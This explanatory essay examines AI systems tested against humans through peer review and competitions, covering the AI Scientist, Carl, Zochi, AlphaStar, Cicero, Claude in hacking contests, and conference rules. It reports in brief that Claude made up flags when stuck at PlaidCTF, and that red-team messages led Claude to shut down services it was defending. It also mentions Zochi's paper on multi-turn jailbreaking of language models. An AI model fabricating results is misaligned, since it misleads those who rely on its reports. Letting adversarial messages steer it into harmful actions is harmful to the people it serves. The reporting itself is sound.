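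People also did part of the research for the pest paper. The system had trouble getting real-world data by itself, so the team chose several datasets on Kaggle, a data-sharing site, and picked an idea that suited one of them. They then downloaded that dataset by hand and cut it to a tenth of its size to speed up the experiments. None of this changed the text of the paper, but choosing suitable data is a large part of applied research.

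The team argues that selecting papers did not alter any of them. Without the selection, the same three manuscripts would still have existed among many others, at a greater total cost. In the 2025 report, the team compares its role to that of a professor who decides which students' work is ready to submit, and says it wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that survives peer review, rather than how often it does so. The comparison is reasonable because human authors also abandon weak projects and submit their better ones. But peer review normally also tests the professor's judgement, and in this case people supplied that judgement.

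### What one success in three is worth

The workshop's acceptance rate gives a first idea of how impressive the result is. Suppose a typical author submits three papers, each with an independent 70% chance of acceptance. The chance that the workshop rejects all three is 0.3³, or 2.7%, so the author gets at least one accepted about 97% of the time. The chance of exactly one acceptance is 3 × 0.7 × 0.3², or 18.9%. The AI Scientist's one acceptance is therefore below the typical author's average of 2.1, but about 22% of typical authors would also get one or none.

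Three papers are too few to estimate a pass rate precisely. One success in three is consistent with any true rate from about 1% to 91%, at the 95% confidence level. Even that range is valid only if the papers were a random sample of the system's work, which they were not.

Choosing the best of several drafts can raise the chance of passing review. If each draft has the same independent chance *p* of passing, and the tester can always recognise a draft that would pass, the best of *k* drafts passes with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The selection behind the most successful paper involved eight experiments and 24 write-ups.

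| Chance that a single draft passes | Best of 8 passes | Best of 24 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 38% |
| 5% | 34% | 71% |
| 10% | 57% | 92% |
| 20% | 83% | More than 99% |

A system that writes an acceptable paper only one time in twenty could therefore match the workshop's 70% acceptance rate if someone with perfect judgement chose from 24 drafts for each submission.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how likely an unselected draft was to pass. If the team's judgement was perfect, none of the 13 write-ups behind the two rejected papers would have passed, and at least one of the 24 behind the successful paper would have. A pass rate of about 4% per write-up fits this pattern best. If the team's choices were no better than chance, the three papers were a random sample, and the best estimate is one in three. The truth is probably in between. The team ranked the successful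 paper first in its own scoring, which suggests it could to some extent tell good drafts from bad ones. But write-ups of the same idea share many of its strengths and faults, so 24 of them count as fewer than 24 independent attempts.

The successful paper also came from the idea with by far the most write-ups. Selection would produce that pattern, but three ideas are too few to show that selection was the cause.

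### What the reviewers missed

The successful paper is about compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. A network that has learned from "3+4" and "7*2", for instance, should also be able to work out "3*4". The AI Scientist proposed to encourage this ability by adding a penalty to the quantity that the network minimises during training:

L_total = L_main + λ L_comp

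L_main measures the errors in the network's answers. L_comp is the average squared change in the network's internal state from one symbol to the next, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The paper reports that the penalty did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

This result is meaningful only if the network was tested on expressions that were not in its training data. The paper describes its test set as 200 expressions "not seen during training", but the team examined the code and found that nothing prevented the same expression from appearing in both sets. The team generated the data ten times and wrote in the 2025 report that, on average, about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set.

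The real overlap was probably close to 100%. The team's published code combines two digits from 1 to 9 with an operator, so addition and multiplication give only 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 possible expressions. After 1,000 random draws for the training set, the chance that any particular expression is still missing is (161/162)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. The 57% figure is consistent with counting each repeated test question only once. A test set of 200 random draws contains about 115 different expressions, nearly all of them also in the training set, and 115 divided by 200 is about 57%.

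This error undermines the paper's main conclusion, because the network could have answered most of the test from memory. The experiment therefore could not show whether the penalty helps with new combinations. The team says only that the overlap could significantly affect the reliability of the results. A suspicious reader might have noticed the problem without seeing the code, because the paper's examples have two single digits and one operator, and the four basic operators allow at most 400 such expressions, fewer than the 1,000 in the training set.

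The team found other faults:

- The paper says that the penalty applies to the network's hidden states, which carry information from one step to the next. In the code it applies to the embeddings, the numbers that represent each input symbol.
- An appendix reports that adding an attention mechanism, which lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input, made little difference. The paper's own graph shows the network with attention reaching 100% accuracy, well above the basic network.
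- The paper credits a 2016 textbook for the type of network it uses, the LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997.

Two of the three reviewers let the team publish their reviews. Both reviews recommend acceptance, and neither mentions any of these problems. One reviewer repeats the claim about hidden states and suggests trying an architecture with attention, apparently unaware that the appendix describes a test of attention. ICBINB did not require reviewers to read appendices. The other reviewer gave the paper a 6 and reported a confidence of 2 out of 5, which on the review form means that the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

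The reviewers noticed that something was wrong with the rejected papers. The paper on mislabelled data reports that temperature scaling, a method for correcting a model's overconfidence, brought limited improvements, and one reviewer wrote that its effect was unclear. The team found the reason in the code. The system had written the temperature scaling function but never used it. The pest paper claims to study training on several datasets together, but its code trains a separate model on each. One reviewer found that part unclear and gave the paper a 3. Another gave it a 7 and credited it with analysing the effect of such training, though reviewers often disagree about human-written papers too.

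Peer reviewers rarely audit code, and they have little reason to for a four-page workshop paper, so the fact that these reviewers missed problems is weak evidence that they did a poor job by the workshop's standards. It is better evidence that their scores measured whether the paper had an interesting question and a plausible, readable account of what happened. Nobody audited the 40 human papers in the same way, so it is impossible to say whether the AI's paper was less reliable than the human papers with similar scores.

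### The team's case and Schneider's objection

Lu and colleagues call submission to blind peer review perhaps "the ultimate and fairest test" of their system. They argue that machine-written science should face the same assessment as human science. In the 2025 report, they add that researchers need to study the quality of AI-generated work because AI systems are improving quickly, and that submitting a small sample with permission is one of the best ways to do so. They also raise the possibility that reviewers should judge such work on its merits before learning its source, to avoid bias against AI. Other systems, such as Carl and Zochi, also had papers accepted around that time, but humans helped more in producing them.

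Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thinks the test was too easy. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*, she says a mediocre graduate student would surely get one paper in three accepted at a venue that takes 70% of submissions. The arithmetic supports her, since even an author whose papers each had only a 30% chance of acceptance would get at least one of three accepted about 66% of the time.

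But Schneider also says that a graduate student might need a full semester to produce a first accepted workshop paper. Jeff Clune, one of the project's leaders, estimates that the AI Scientist needed about 15 hours and $140. His estimate makes the system look cheaper than it was, because the discarded work also cost money. If $140 is the cost of one full run, the eight experiments behind the successful paper would have cost about $1,100, plus the time of the people who sorted through the results. Even that is far less than a semester of a student's time.

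The team reviewed all three papers as if for ICLR's main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions that year, and concluded that none was good enough. They gave the successful paper 4 out of 10 by conference standards and 5 by workshop standards, and call the 5 a borderline acceptance. The system's Automated Reviewer, a language model that grades papers, also rated all three below the conference's standard. Clune told Scientific American that the papers "are okay but not great". In the supplement, Yamada and colleagues advise against taking the scientific content of the system's papers at face value, and suggest treating the papers as hints of ideas that researchers could follow up.

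Conferences have since had to decide how to handle AI-written papers submitted without permission. ICLR's policy for its 2026 conference requires authors to disclose their use of language models in research, and it requires a human author to be accountable for the work even if a model produced all of it. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for that year, told Scientific American that the main conference does not allow purely AI-written papers, but that conferences and journals usually have no reliable way to detect them.

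## Peer review without permission

Two start-ups, Autoscience Institute (with its system Carl) and Intology (with its system Zochi), also got AI-written papers into ICLR workshops in early 2025. Unlike Sakana AI, they had not asked the organisers. Intology later got a Zochi paper into the main proceedings of a leading conference on language processing, which accepts only about one submission in five.

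### Carl

Carl, an AI system, reads published research, proposes hypotheses, writes and runs code to test them, and drafts a paper on the results. Autoscience submitted four of Carl's papers to workshops, which accepted three. AI News' *Autoscience Carl the first AI scientist writing peer reviewed papers* (2025) reports that the papers were in the Tiny Papers track. The review was double-blind, and according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026), the reviewers did not know that Carl was an AI.

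Autoscience's staff told Carl to continue or stop at certain stages, to avoid wasting computing power. They also checked its citations and formatting, and copied text by hand from models that Carl could not access by itself. For the first paper, they helped write the related work section and polish the language. Autoscience says the signals to continue or stop did not affect the details of the research, but they did affect which research became a paper. The AI Scientist made most of the comparable decisions itself while its experiments were running.

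Before submitting anything, the staff reviewed every line of Carl's code, reran the experiments and checked that the ideas were new. Researchers from several universities then examined the work at a hackathon. These checks might well have caught an error like the overlapping test data in the AI Scientist's best paper. As a result, though, the reviewers saw only papers that had passed a human inspection, and AI News does not report how many failed.

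Autoscience made Carl's role public in early March 2025, after the acceptances and before the conference in April. It withdrew the papers from the workshops, saying that conferences needed time to write rules for such work. In April it announced that another workshop had accepted a full-length paper by an improved version of Carl. The company said that people had edited only the citations and formatting (Buntz, 2025, *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically...*). The paper used a language model's internal activity at the start of a response to predict whether the model would refuse a request, and it reported 93.1% accuracy.

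Autoscience presented the three acceptances out of four for its system, Carl, as a better result than Sakana AI's one out of three. But if both systems were equally likely to succeed and four of the seven papers passed, Carl would have at least three of the four acceptances about 37% of the time by chance. The result is also ordinary for a workshop. Intology puts acceptance rates at such workshops at about 60–70%, and at those rates an author who submits four independent papers gets at least three accepted between 48% and 65% of the time.

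### Zochi

Intology gave Zochi a general research area, "novel jailbreaking methods". Jailbreaking means getting a language model to answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. According to Intology's *Zochi Publishes a Paper*, the system chose to study attacks that take several turns of a conversation, designed an automated method and ran the experiments. An ICLR workshop accepted a preliminary version under the name "Siege". Zochi then improved the method and ran more experiments for a longer paper, "Tempest", which Intology submitted to the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

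ACL accepted "Tempest" for its main proceedings, a much harder test than any of the workshops. The paper received a final meta-review score of 4, which Intology says put it in the top 8.2% of submissions. ACL (2025) reports that it accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions for the main conference, or about 20%. If Intology's figure is right, "Tempest" scored well above the cutoff.

Intology calls Zochi the first AI system to "independently" pass peer review at a conference of this rank, but people did a good deal of the work. They made the figures, fixed formatting and small writing errors, reviewed the draft several times, and checked all the results and code. They also wrote the rebuttal to the reviewers' criticisms without Zochi's help. Reviewers can change their minds after reading a rebuttal, so the final score may partly reflect how well Intology's researchers defended the paper.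 The scores before the rebuttal would be better evidence of Zochi's ability, but Intology gives only the final score.

Intology announced Zochi's role after ACL accepted the paper and does not mention telling the organisers or reviewers beforehand. Unlike Autoscience, it did not announce a withdrawal. Its researchers remained the paper's authors and took responsibility for the results. Intology recommends crediting AI systems in the acknowledgements.

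### The complaint about free labour

After the ICLR submissions, academics complained that the companies had used unpaid reviewers to test and publicise their products. Eliot Cowan, Autoscience's chief executive, told Buntz that peer review "builds credibility for the automated research scientists we're building", as it does for human scientists, and that it also contributes to the scientific community. Intology used its announcement of the ACL paper to present plans for a public release and a form for joining the trial. A year later, *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab* (Buntz, 2026) opened with the company's claim to the first peer-reviewed research by an AI system. This was useful publicity, though it does not show that investors relied on the claim.

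Autoscience replied that legitimate findings belong in the public record regardless of who or what produced them, and Intology replied that contributions should be "judged by their substance rather than their source". Intology added that it had submitted only one paper to ACL, partly to avoid overwhelming the review process.

This defends publishing AI-written research, but the critics objected to using reviewers without asking them. Autoscience also said that people should be able to tell purely AI-generated work from human work, which the reviewers of its own papers could not do during review. A better defence would be that companies have long submitted papers that help sell their products, and reviewers judge those without special consent. That defence fits Zochi's ACL paper fairly well, because the conference got a paper in return for its reviewers' time. It fits Carl's first papers less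 well, because Autoscience withdrew them after getting the reviewers' verdict, which left the workshops with nothing for the reviewers' work.

### What the missing permission did to the evidence

The tests without permission were better measurements in one respect. Carl's reviewers, unlike the AI Scientist's, had no warning to make them suspicious and no chance to opt out, so suspicion and opt-outs could not affect the scores.

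The evidence is weaker in most other respects. Sakana AI and the organisers fixed the number of papers at three before the reviews, so the number of submissions was public. With Carl and Zochi, the public has only the companies' word for that number. Autoscience did disclose its one rejection, and there is no sign that Intology hid any, but a company whose papers had all failed would have had little reason to announce it. If twenty companies each quietly submit one paper to a selective conference, and each paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, at least one company will succeed about 64% of the time, and its announcement may be the only one the public sees. Even if nobody hid anything, one acceptance from one submission is consistent with any true success rate above 2.5%, at the 95% confidence level.

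Nobody had agreed in advance on how much people could help, either, or on what would happen to the papers afterwards.

| | AI Scientist | Carl's first papers | Zochi at ACL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers warned | Yes | No | Intology reports no warning |
| Who set the number of papers | Team, after consulting organisers | Company | Company |
| Papers that passed | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Main human contribution | Chose ideas and manuscripts | Stopped some projects, checked code and citations, helped write one paper | Chose the field, checked results, made figures, answered reviewers |
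| After the verdict | Withdrawn, as agreed beforehand | Withdrawn by the company | Kept for publication |

The success rates in the table therefore do not rank the three systems, because the venues differed in difficulty and the companies gave different kinds of help. An agreement with the organisers gives someone outside the company a chance to ask about human help before the result is known, although it does not remove that help, as the choice of the AI Scientist's papers showed.

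### AI-written papers in ordinary submissions

In *Position*, a paper on how automated submissions could overwhelm conferences, Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a later test. They submitted one AI-written paper to check that the process could run automatically, then promptly removed it. They were testing whether submission was possible, so the result does not help measure the quality of AI research.

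Much larger numbers come from authors who were not running a test. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026) covers all 801 submissions to a workshop on how neural networks work internally. Andy Arditi, Iván Arcuschin and Andrew Lee, who chaired the programme of the workshop, held at ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference, ran each paper through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a passage reads as AI-written. Papers that Pangram rated as heavily AI-generated were accepted much less often than the rest. Of the papers the workshop chose as "spotlights", more than 90% had less than a quarter of their text flagged.

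This evidence includes the failures, which company announcements may leave out, but Pangram detects only a style of writing, not who had the ideas or ran the experiments. A researcher with good results may let a model write them up, and someone else may submit a model's output without reading it. Reviewers at the workshop often complained about low-effort AI papers, so many of them were not judging blind, and the style may have lowered some papers' scores. The low acceptance rate therefore reflects the mix of AI-written papers that people submitted in 2026. Papers that a company had chosen and checked, as Intology did, could do much better.

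The chairs also found signs of mass production. The workshop had received 320 submissions only seven months earlier. The share of single-author papers rose from about 9% in 2024 to 24% in 2026, and these papers had more AI-written text than average. One person was first author on six papers.

### New rules at conferences

Autoscience had said that conferences needed time to write rules. Most of the rules conferences have since written deal with the flood of ordinary AI-assisted papers, but they also affect anyone who wants to repeat a covert test.

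For its 2026 conference, ICLR said it would reject without review any paper that made extensive use of language models and did not disclose it. Detection software could draw attention to a paper, but a senior reviewer had to find concrete evidence, such as false claims or references to papers that do not exist. The organisers checked references automatically against bibliographic databases. This check made many mistakes, such as flagging references whose foreign titles the authors had translated, so at least three people looked at every paper with a flagged reference. Of 19,525 submissions, ICLR rejected 779 without review, for violations of all kinds.

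This enforcement mostly catches careless submissions. A paper like Carl's, whose citations people had corrected by hand, would probably have passed the reference check. But submitting it without disclosure would now break the conference's rules, so a company that publicised its success would be admitting a violation.

NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, relied more heavily on detection in its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view. The track required people to write the final text, with AI used only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The organisers enforced this with Pangram, which divides a paper into passages, estimates the probability that each contains AI-written text, and flags those above 0.75 (NeurIPS, 2026). With the usual passage length of 250 to 350 words, Pangram flagged every passage in 28% of the 969 submissions.

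The organisers suspected that long passages could make a little AI text look like a lot, so they switched to passages of about 100 words. They then used three thresholds for rejection without review:

- A score of at least 90% was enough by itself, and 77 papers reached it.
- A score of at least 80% led to rejection if there was other evidence, such as another rejected submission by the same author or several single-author papers. This removed 79 papers.
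- A score of at least 50% was enough if the authors had denied using AI or had not made a declaration, which removed 22.

For another 123 papers, the organisers gave authors a chance to prove, with a version history, that the ideas and the final checks were their own. In total, almost a third of submissions faced rejection or a demand for evidence.

The main danger of this method is punishing people who wrote their own papers. To test for this, the organisers ran the usual version of Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, before ChatGPT existed, and none scored even 50%. With a sample that small, the true rate of false alarms could still be about 2%, which would mean around 19 human-written papers wrongly flagged in a track of this size. Other audits put the rate below 0.1%. The method also misses some AI papers. The organisers had ChatGPT write ten position papers, and with the shorter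 passages only seven scored 90% or more.

Unlike some conferences, FAccT, which covers fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, is relaxing its rules on AI-generated text. It banned such text in 2026 but will allow it for 2027 if authors disclose it and take full responsibility for it, as *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) explains.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, also allows AI-written text with disclosure. Its organisers are more concerned about authors who do not understand their own results, because AI tools now make it much easier to solve important open problems without knowing the field. For 2027, STOC therefore gave up anonymous submission, limited each author to five papers and decided to publish every submission. Authors must also send a 20- to 30-minute video in which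 at least one of them explains the work on camera. AI may help with the slides but not give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

STOC lists 1,665 submissions despite the limit, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years and slightly more than the organisers had expected under the new rules. For 2027, ICLR also limits authors to twenty papers each, or one if they have never published at a major conference in the field.

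Publishing every submission online, including rejected papers, with the authors' names would make it harder for a company to announce one success and hide nine rejections. Arditi and his colleagues recommend this for all venues to make authors feel responsible for what they submit, with the names hidden until the reviews are finished. ICLR's main conference already does this. STOC's version reveals the names from the start, which rules out blind review.

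### Testing whether authors understand their papers

A video shows that an author can present a paper, but it doesn't let reviewers ask questions. *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) proposes a supervised exam on the author's own manuscript. A language model reads the paper and the author's account of what they contributed, then writes questions and grades the answers. Some questions ask the author to explain a choice the paper leaves unexplained, or to name a realistic condition under which the method would fail. Others ask about background concepts, or which of several versions of a detail matches the paper.

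Payan and colleagues tried the exam on 31 researchers, mostly PhD students. Each answered eight questions about a paper of their own and eight about an unfamiliar one, with fifteen minutes for each set. A randomly chosen score on a researcher's own paper was higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar paper about 90% of the time. The team found no significant difference between people whose unfamiliar paper was in their field and those whose unfamiliar paper was outside it, though each group had only about fifteen people.

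Identifying people who did not write their papers would be harder in practice than in the study. The participants received the unfamiliar paper a day in advance, but they did not know exactly what the system was for and had nothing to gain by studying. Someone who had submitted an AI-written paper under their own name would have a strong reason to learn it well, perhaps with help from the model that wrote it. Payan and colleagues accept that an expert could pass without having done the work, and that a genuine author could fail on a part that a colleague wrote. They advise against treating a failed exam as proof of misconduct.

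They also see learning the paper as a benefit, because the exam is meant to measure whether someone knows enough to check the work and take responsibility for it. Intology's researchers, who verified Zochi's results and answered the ACL reviewers themselves, would probably pass. Autoscience might find it harder to put forward an author for everything Carl writes because, as Cowan told Buntz, "sometimes we produce more papers than we can even read ourselves".

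## Contests entered quietly and contests entered openly

A contest can give an AI system dozens of results in a few days, while a company that submits one paper to a conference gets one decision. In many contests, a computer also calculates the score. Contests are therefore a more precise test of skill than peer review. Secrecy is also less necessary when a computer does the scoring, because it does not mark an entry down for coming from an AI.

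### AlphaStar and Cicero

Companies entered game-playing systems anonymously several years before GPT-4 was tested on exams. In 2019 Google's AI lab DeepMind entered AlphaStar, which plays the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, in the public ranked league on Battle.net, the game's official server. An earlier version played 60 games with each of the game's three races, and the final version started from those ratings and played 30 more with each. DeepMind (2019) reports that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players and reached Grandmaster, the top tier, with all three races.

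AlphaStar's games, like the AI Scientist's papers, were blind submissions with notice. In July 2019 Blizzard, the game's publisher, told European players that they might meet AlphaStar and that it would stay anonymous. Its opponents had no idea that they were playing a computer, according to The Register's *DeepMind's AI bot proves better than 99.8% of fleshy humans* (2019). That was true of any single game, despite the general warning. Scientific American reports that players could opt in to such games. Vice describes an opt-out, but also quotes the researchers' statement that most players "opted in".

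Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances in private messages and then move at the same time. Between August and October 2022 it played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, and sent an average of 130 messages per game, according to Meta. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The players were anonymous, and Meta did not identify Cicero to them. No player wrote anything during the games that showed they suspected a machine, though one raised the possibility in a chat afterwards.

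Cicero learned partly from messages people had written on the same website, which probably helped it blend in. According to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (2022), these messages may contain personal information.

Secrecy mattered in both tests because the opponents' behaviour affects the result. A StarCraft player who knows the opponent is a machine can try odd tactics that would fail against a person. Diplomacy players can refuse to ally with a machine, however good its proposals are.

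A rating based on many games is much stronger evidence than a single verdict. In the Elo system used in chess, which resembles the ratings in online leagues, player A's expected chance of beating player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the players' ratings. After the game, A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. If K is 32, beating an equal adds 16 points, and beating someone rated 200 points higher adds about 24. One lucky win therefore raises a rating only slightly, and the league then finds the player a stronger opponent, who will probably win the points back.

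If a player wins 15 of 30 games against opponents with a known rating, the player's true strength is within about 130 points of that rating at the 95% confidence level. After 45 wins in 90 games, the margin shrinks to about 73 points. A single win, like Zochi's single acceptance, is consistent with any chance of success above 2.5%, so the winner could be more than 600 points weaker than the loser. An acceptance also depends on a few reviewers, while a league result depends on games against many opponents.

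### Claude in hacking contests

In 2025 Anthropic entered its language model, Claude, in seven computer security contests. Most were capture-the-flag contests (CTFs), in which the organisers set puzzles about subjects such as codes and flawed software. Solving a puzzle reveals a "flag", a unique string of characters that the team submits to the contest's website, which checks it automatically and awards points. Two were cyber defence competitions, in which each team keeps a computer network running while a "red team" working for the organisers attacks it.

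Anthropic gives the following results. The last column shows what the evidence suggests about the organisers' knowledge.

| Contest (2025) | Claude's result | Did the organisers know? |
|---|---|---|
| Western regional college defence qualifier, February | 10th of 28 | Almost certainly |
| PicoCTF, March | 297th of 10,460, with 32 of 41 tasks | Not stated |
| Hack The Box's AI vs Human contest, March | 30th of 161, with 19 of 20 tasks | Yes |
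| Western regional college defence final, March | 6th of 9 | Almost certainly |
| PlaidCTF, April | No tasks solved | Not stated |
| DEF CON qualifier, April | No tasks solved | Not stated |
| Airbnb's contest for technology companies, June | 39th of about 180, with 15 of 30 tasks | Not stated |

Anthropic says it entered the contests "quietly", so the other competitors presumably did not know. The organisers of the defence competitions must have known, because their red team attacked Claude less aggressively than the human teams in the qualifier. In the final, Claude did not have to defend physical devices such as security cameras, because Anthropic could not reproduce them. The Hack The Box contest had a track for AI teams. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) list a team from a leading AI lab that had accepted their invitation and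 finished 30th with 19 tasks, exactly Claude's result. Anthropic may have entered PicoCTF and the other three contests covertly.

The secrecy lasted about six months. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* revealed the entries in August 2025, just before Anthropic researcher Keane Lucas presented them at the DEF CON hacker conference. The article says the entries took place over "the past year", but the version in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* newsletter says "the past few months", which fits the first date Anthropic gives, 8 February.

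PicoCTF is for school and college students. Lucas told Axios that he entered the contest on a whim from a hotel, and began by pasting the first task into Claude's ordinary chat website. He had to download a tool for Claude, which then solved the task at once. When staff stepped in, it was mostly to install software. Claude progressed most slowly while a person was passing it tasks by hand, and did much better once it could use a computer with standard security tools. It placed in the top 3% of all registered teams, and in the top 5% of the 6,533 teams that solved at least one task.

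Claude's best and worst moments in these contests both came from working unattended. In the Hack The Box contest, Lucas started it 32 minutes late because he was moving into a new apartment, then left it running while he carried boxes. Anthropic calculates that it would have finished 22nd, ahead of all the other AI teams, if it had started on time. In the defence final, Claude could never log in to one server, because the server showed an animated aquarium made of text characters to anyone who connected. The animation filled up the limited amount of text that Claude can process at once. The system then summarised that text for a fresh copy of Claude, which had no record of trying to log in. Lucas pointed out that a person would have stopped the animation with a keystroke.

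During the defence qualifier, Claude eventually drifted into philosophical musing instead of working. At PlaidCTF it made up flags when it was stuck, according to DEF CON's *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You* (2025). Claude solved nothing there, but neither did about 70% of the teams, so its score mainly shows that the contest was too hard to measure its ability. At the Airbnb contest, it solved 13 tasks in the first hour and reached fourth place, but solved only two more in the next two days.

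### When the attackers knew

Anthropic returned to the western regional defence final in March 2026, this time openly. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (qweary, 2026) describes the event from the red team's side. Two Anthropic research fellows entered a team of 30 to 40 Claude agents (copies of the model that can use tools and act by themselves) against eight student teams, and it finished fifth of nine. It kept fewer services running than most of the student teams, but may have completed more of the organisers' business tasks than all eight combined. The judges found over half of its answers to those tasks incomplete or nonsensical.

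The red team knew which team was the AI and used that knowledge. When Claude sent it a boastful message, it replied by suggesting that Claude look more closely at its own systems. Claude then began shutting down services it was supposed to protect, apparently because it believed the red team had compromised them. The red team also sent messages trying to talk Claude into absurd actions. Nobody would attack a student team this way, so the open contest revealed a weakness that a hidden entry might have concealed. A hidden entry would have been a better test of how Claude copes with attacks aimed at people.

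The fifth-place finish is hard to compare with the previous year's sixth place. Anthropic had given each student team $100 of credit to use Claude, so the students were no longer an unaided comparison group. Part of the red team was also using Claude.

### Palisade's open contests

Palisade Research, which studies the dangerous capabilities of AI, argues for announcing AI entries because an open contest with prizes lets many teams search at once for better ways to use a model. Petrov and Volkov explain that testers often underestimate a model because they haven't found the best way to use it. On one hacking benchmark, earlier researchers had reported success rates of up to 40% for GPT-4o, and a Palisade team raised the model's score to 92% after five weeks of work.

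The Hack The Box contest, which Palisade helped to organise, supports this argument. Palisade chose 20 tasks that it expected its own agent to solve about half the time. That agent solved 14, but four of the seven agents on its list solved 19. The best, CAI, came from a security start-up that had spent about 500 hours on its design. An individual who spent 17 hours also solved 19 tasks but finished 13 places lower, because the site ranked teams with equal scores by speed.

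The tasks were unusually convenient for machines because Palisade had chosen puzzles that an agent could solve on its own computer, to make it easy for AI teams to take part. A week later the agents entered Cyber Apocalypse, an annual contest with a much wider range of tasks and 8,129 registered teams.

| Agent | Hack The Box contest, solved of 20 | Cyber Apocalypse, solved of 62 | Place in Cyber Apocalypse |
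|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 | 859th |
| Palisade's version of Claude Code | 19 | 5 | 2,496th |
| Palisade's React&Plan | 14 | 2 | 3,199th |

About two thirds of the tasks in Cyber Apocalypse required contact with outside machines, and Palisade had not designed its agents for that, so their collapse reflects the software around the models more than the models themselves. CAI finished 859th, but according to *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), its makers ran it for only three hours of the five-day contest and stopped when it was 22nd. Hundreds of teams evidently overtook it then, so its final place understates how well it did in the time it used.

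CAI did not always hold its early lead when it kept competing. In a 48-hour contest run by the security company Dragos, it was in first place after seven to eight hours but finished sixth. An AI's place depends heavily on when the contest ends, because agents solve the easier tasks faster than people do and people catch up on the harder ones.

Petrov and Volkov also used Cyber Apocalypse to estimate a time horizon, which is how long a person typically needs for a task that AI solves half the time. Their estimate was about an hour for a median participant. Unlike a percentile rank, this figure doesn't depend on how many weak teams registered. CAI's rank was just outside the top 10% of all registered teams, but only in about the top 22% of the 3,994 teams that solved anything.

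Palisade later tried OpenAI's GPT-5 in several demanding contests. People pasted the tasks into ChatGPT or gave them to OpenAI's coding agent, and sometimes gave the model an error message so it could correct itself. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (2025) reports 25th place among 368 active teams in one contest and 49th among 474 in another.

### AI entries at AtCoder

AtCoder, a Japanese company, runs programming contests in which a computer tests entrants' code. In its heuristic contests, the problems have no perfect answer that can practically be found, so entrants compete to write the program that finds the best solution. Sakana AI entered its system, ALE-Agent, in a series of these contests with AtCoder's special permission, under the account name "fishylene". On 14 December 2025 the agent beat 804 people in a four-hour contest.

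The problem was to plan apple production using machines that make apples and machines that make other machines. ALE-Agent built a rough plan by repeatedly taking whatever step looked best, then improved it by simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse plan to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre one. The agent also let the program rebuild large parts of the plan at once. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be hard for language models and had not foreseen the agent's annealing method. He still thought people did better on the first stage.

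ALE-Agent had several good results before this, its first win. Its rating across contests corresponds to 66th place among active users, which is a better guide to its usual performance than the win. But Sakana AI kept changing the system and the models it used, so the rating partly reflects older versions.

OpenAI has had more dramatic results at AtCoder's world finals, where its system came second in the heuristic division in 2025. In 2026 it played an exhibition match against the finalists in the algorithm division, where each problem has a correct solution. OpenAI sponsored the event, which had a prize of 600,000 yen for anyone who finished first and beat the AI, but nobody won it. The system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. The best human scored 4,300, and two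 of the problems were not solved by any human.

The finalists knew they were competing against an AI, and the prize may have encouraged them to take risks. That could have affected their scores, but it could hardly explain a margin of 4,000 points or make a wrong program pass the tests. The system had no internet access and worked on the hardest problems for hours before solving them. The result was therefore strong evidence of its ability, even though nobody had hidden the AI.

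### Aiden in Parameter Golf

OpenAI's own recruiting contest, Parameter Golf, raised harder questions about identity. It ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026 and asked entrants to train the best possible language model that, together with its code, fits into 16 megabytes. Training could take no more than ten minutes on eight H100s, powerful AI chips made by Nvidia. The score was the number of bits the model needs per byte of unseen text:

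BPB = −Σ log₂ p_t / B

Here p_t is the probability the model gives to the piece of text that actually comes at position t, and B is the length of the text in bytes. A lower score is better, because a model that predicts text well can encode it in fewer bits.

Entrants published their code on GitHub and freely built on one another's work. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, find that the best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058, although a single technique rarely improved a score by more than 1%. OpenAI reran every entry it accepted as a record.

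The start-up Weco entered an agent called Aiden, which read research papers and other entrants' code, ran experiments and published the results that passed its checks. Weco's chief executive, Zhengyao Jiang, reports in *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* (2026) that Aiden made seven of the 47 accepted records, and that the most successful person made three. He also reports that Aiden ran about 1,300 experiments in 22 days, or about one every 24 minutes.

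Almost all the ideas in Aiden's records came from people. For one record, Aiden took gated attention from a published paper, which improved the score from 1.0719 to 1.0680 but made the model too large. Aiden then compressed the model to fit the limit, which cancelled nearly all the gain. After another entrant published a better way of dividing text into pieces, Aiden combined it with the other two ideas and reached 1.0655. Jiang calls most of this good execution and argues that execution is often what holds research back.

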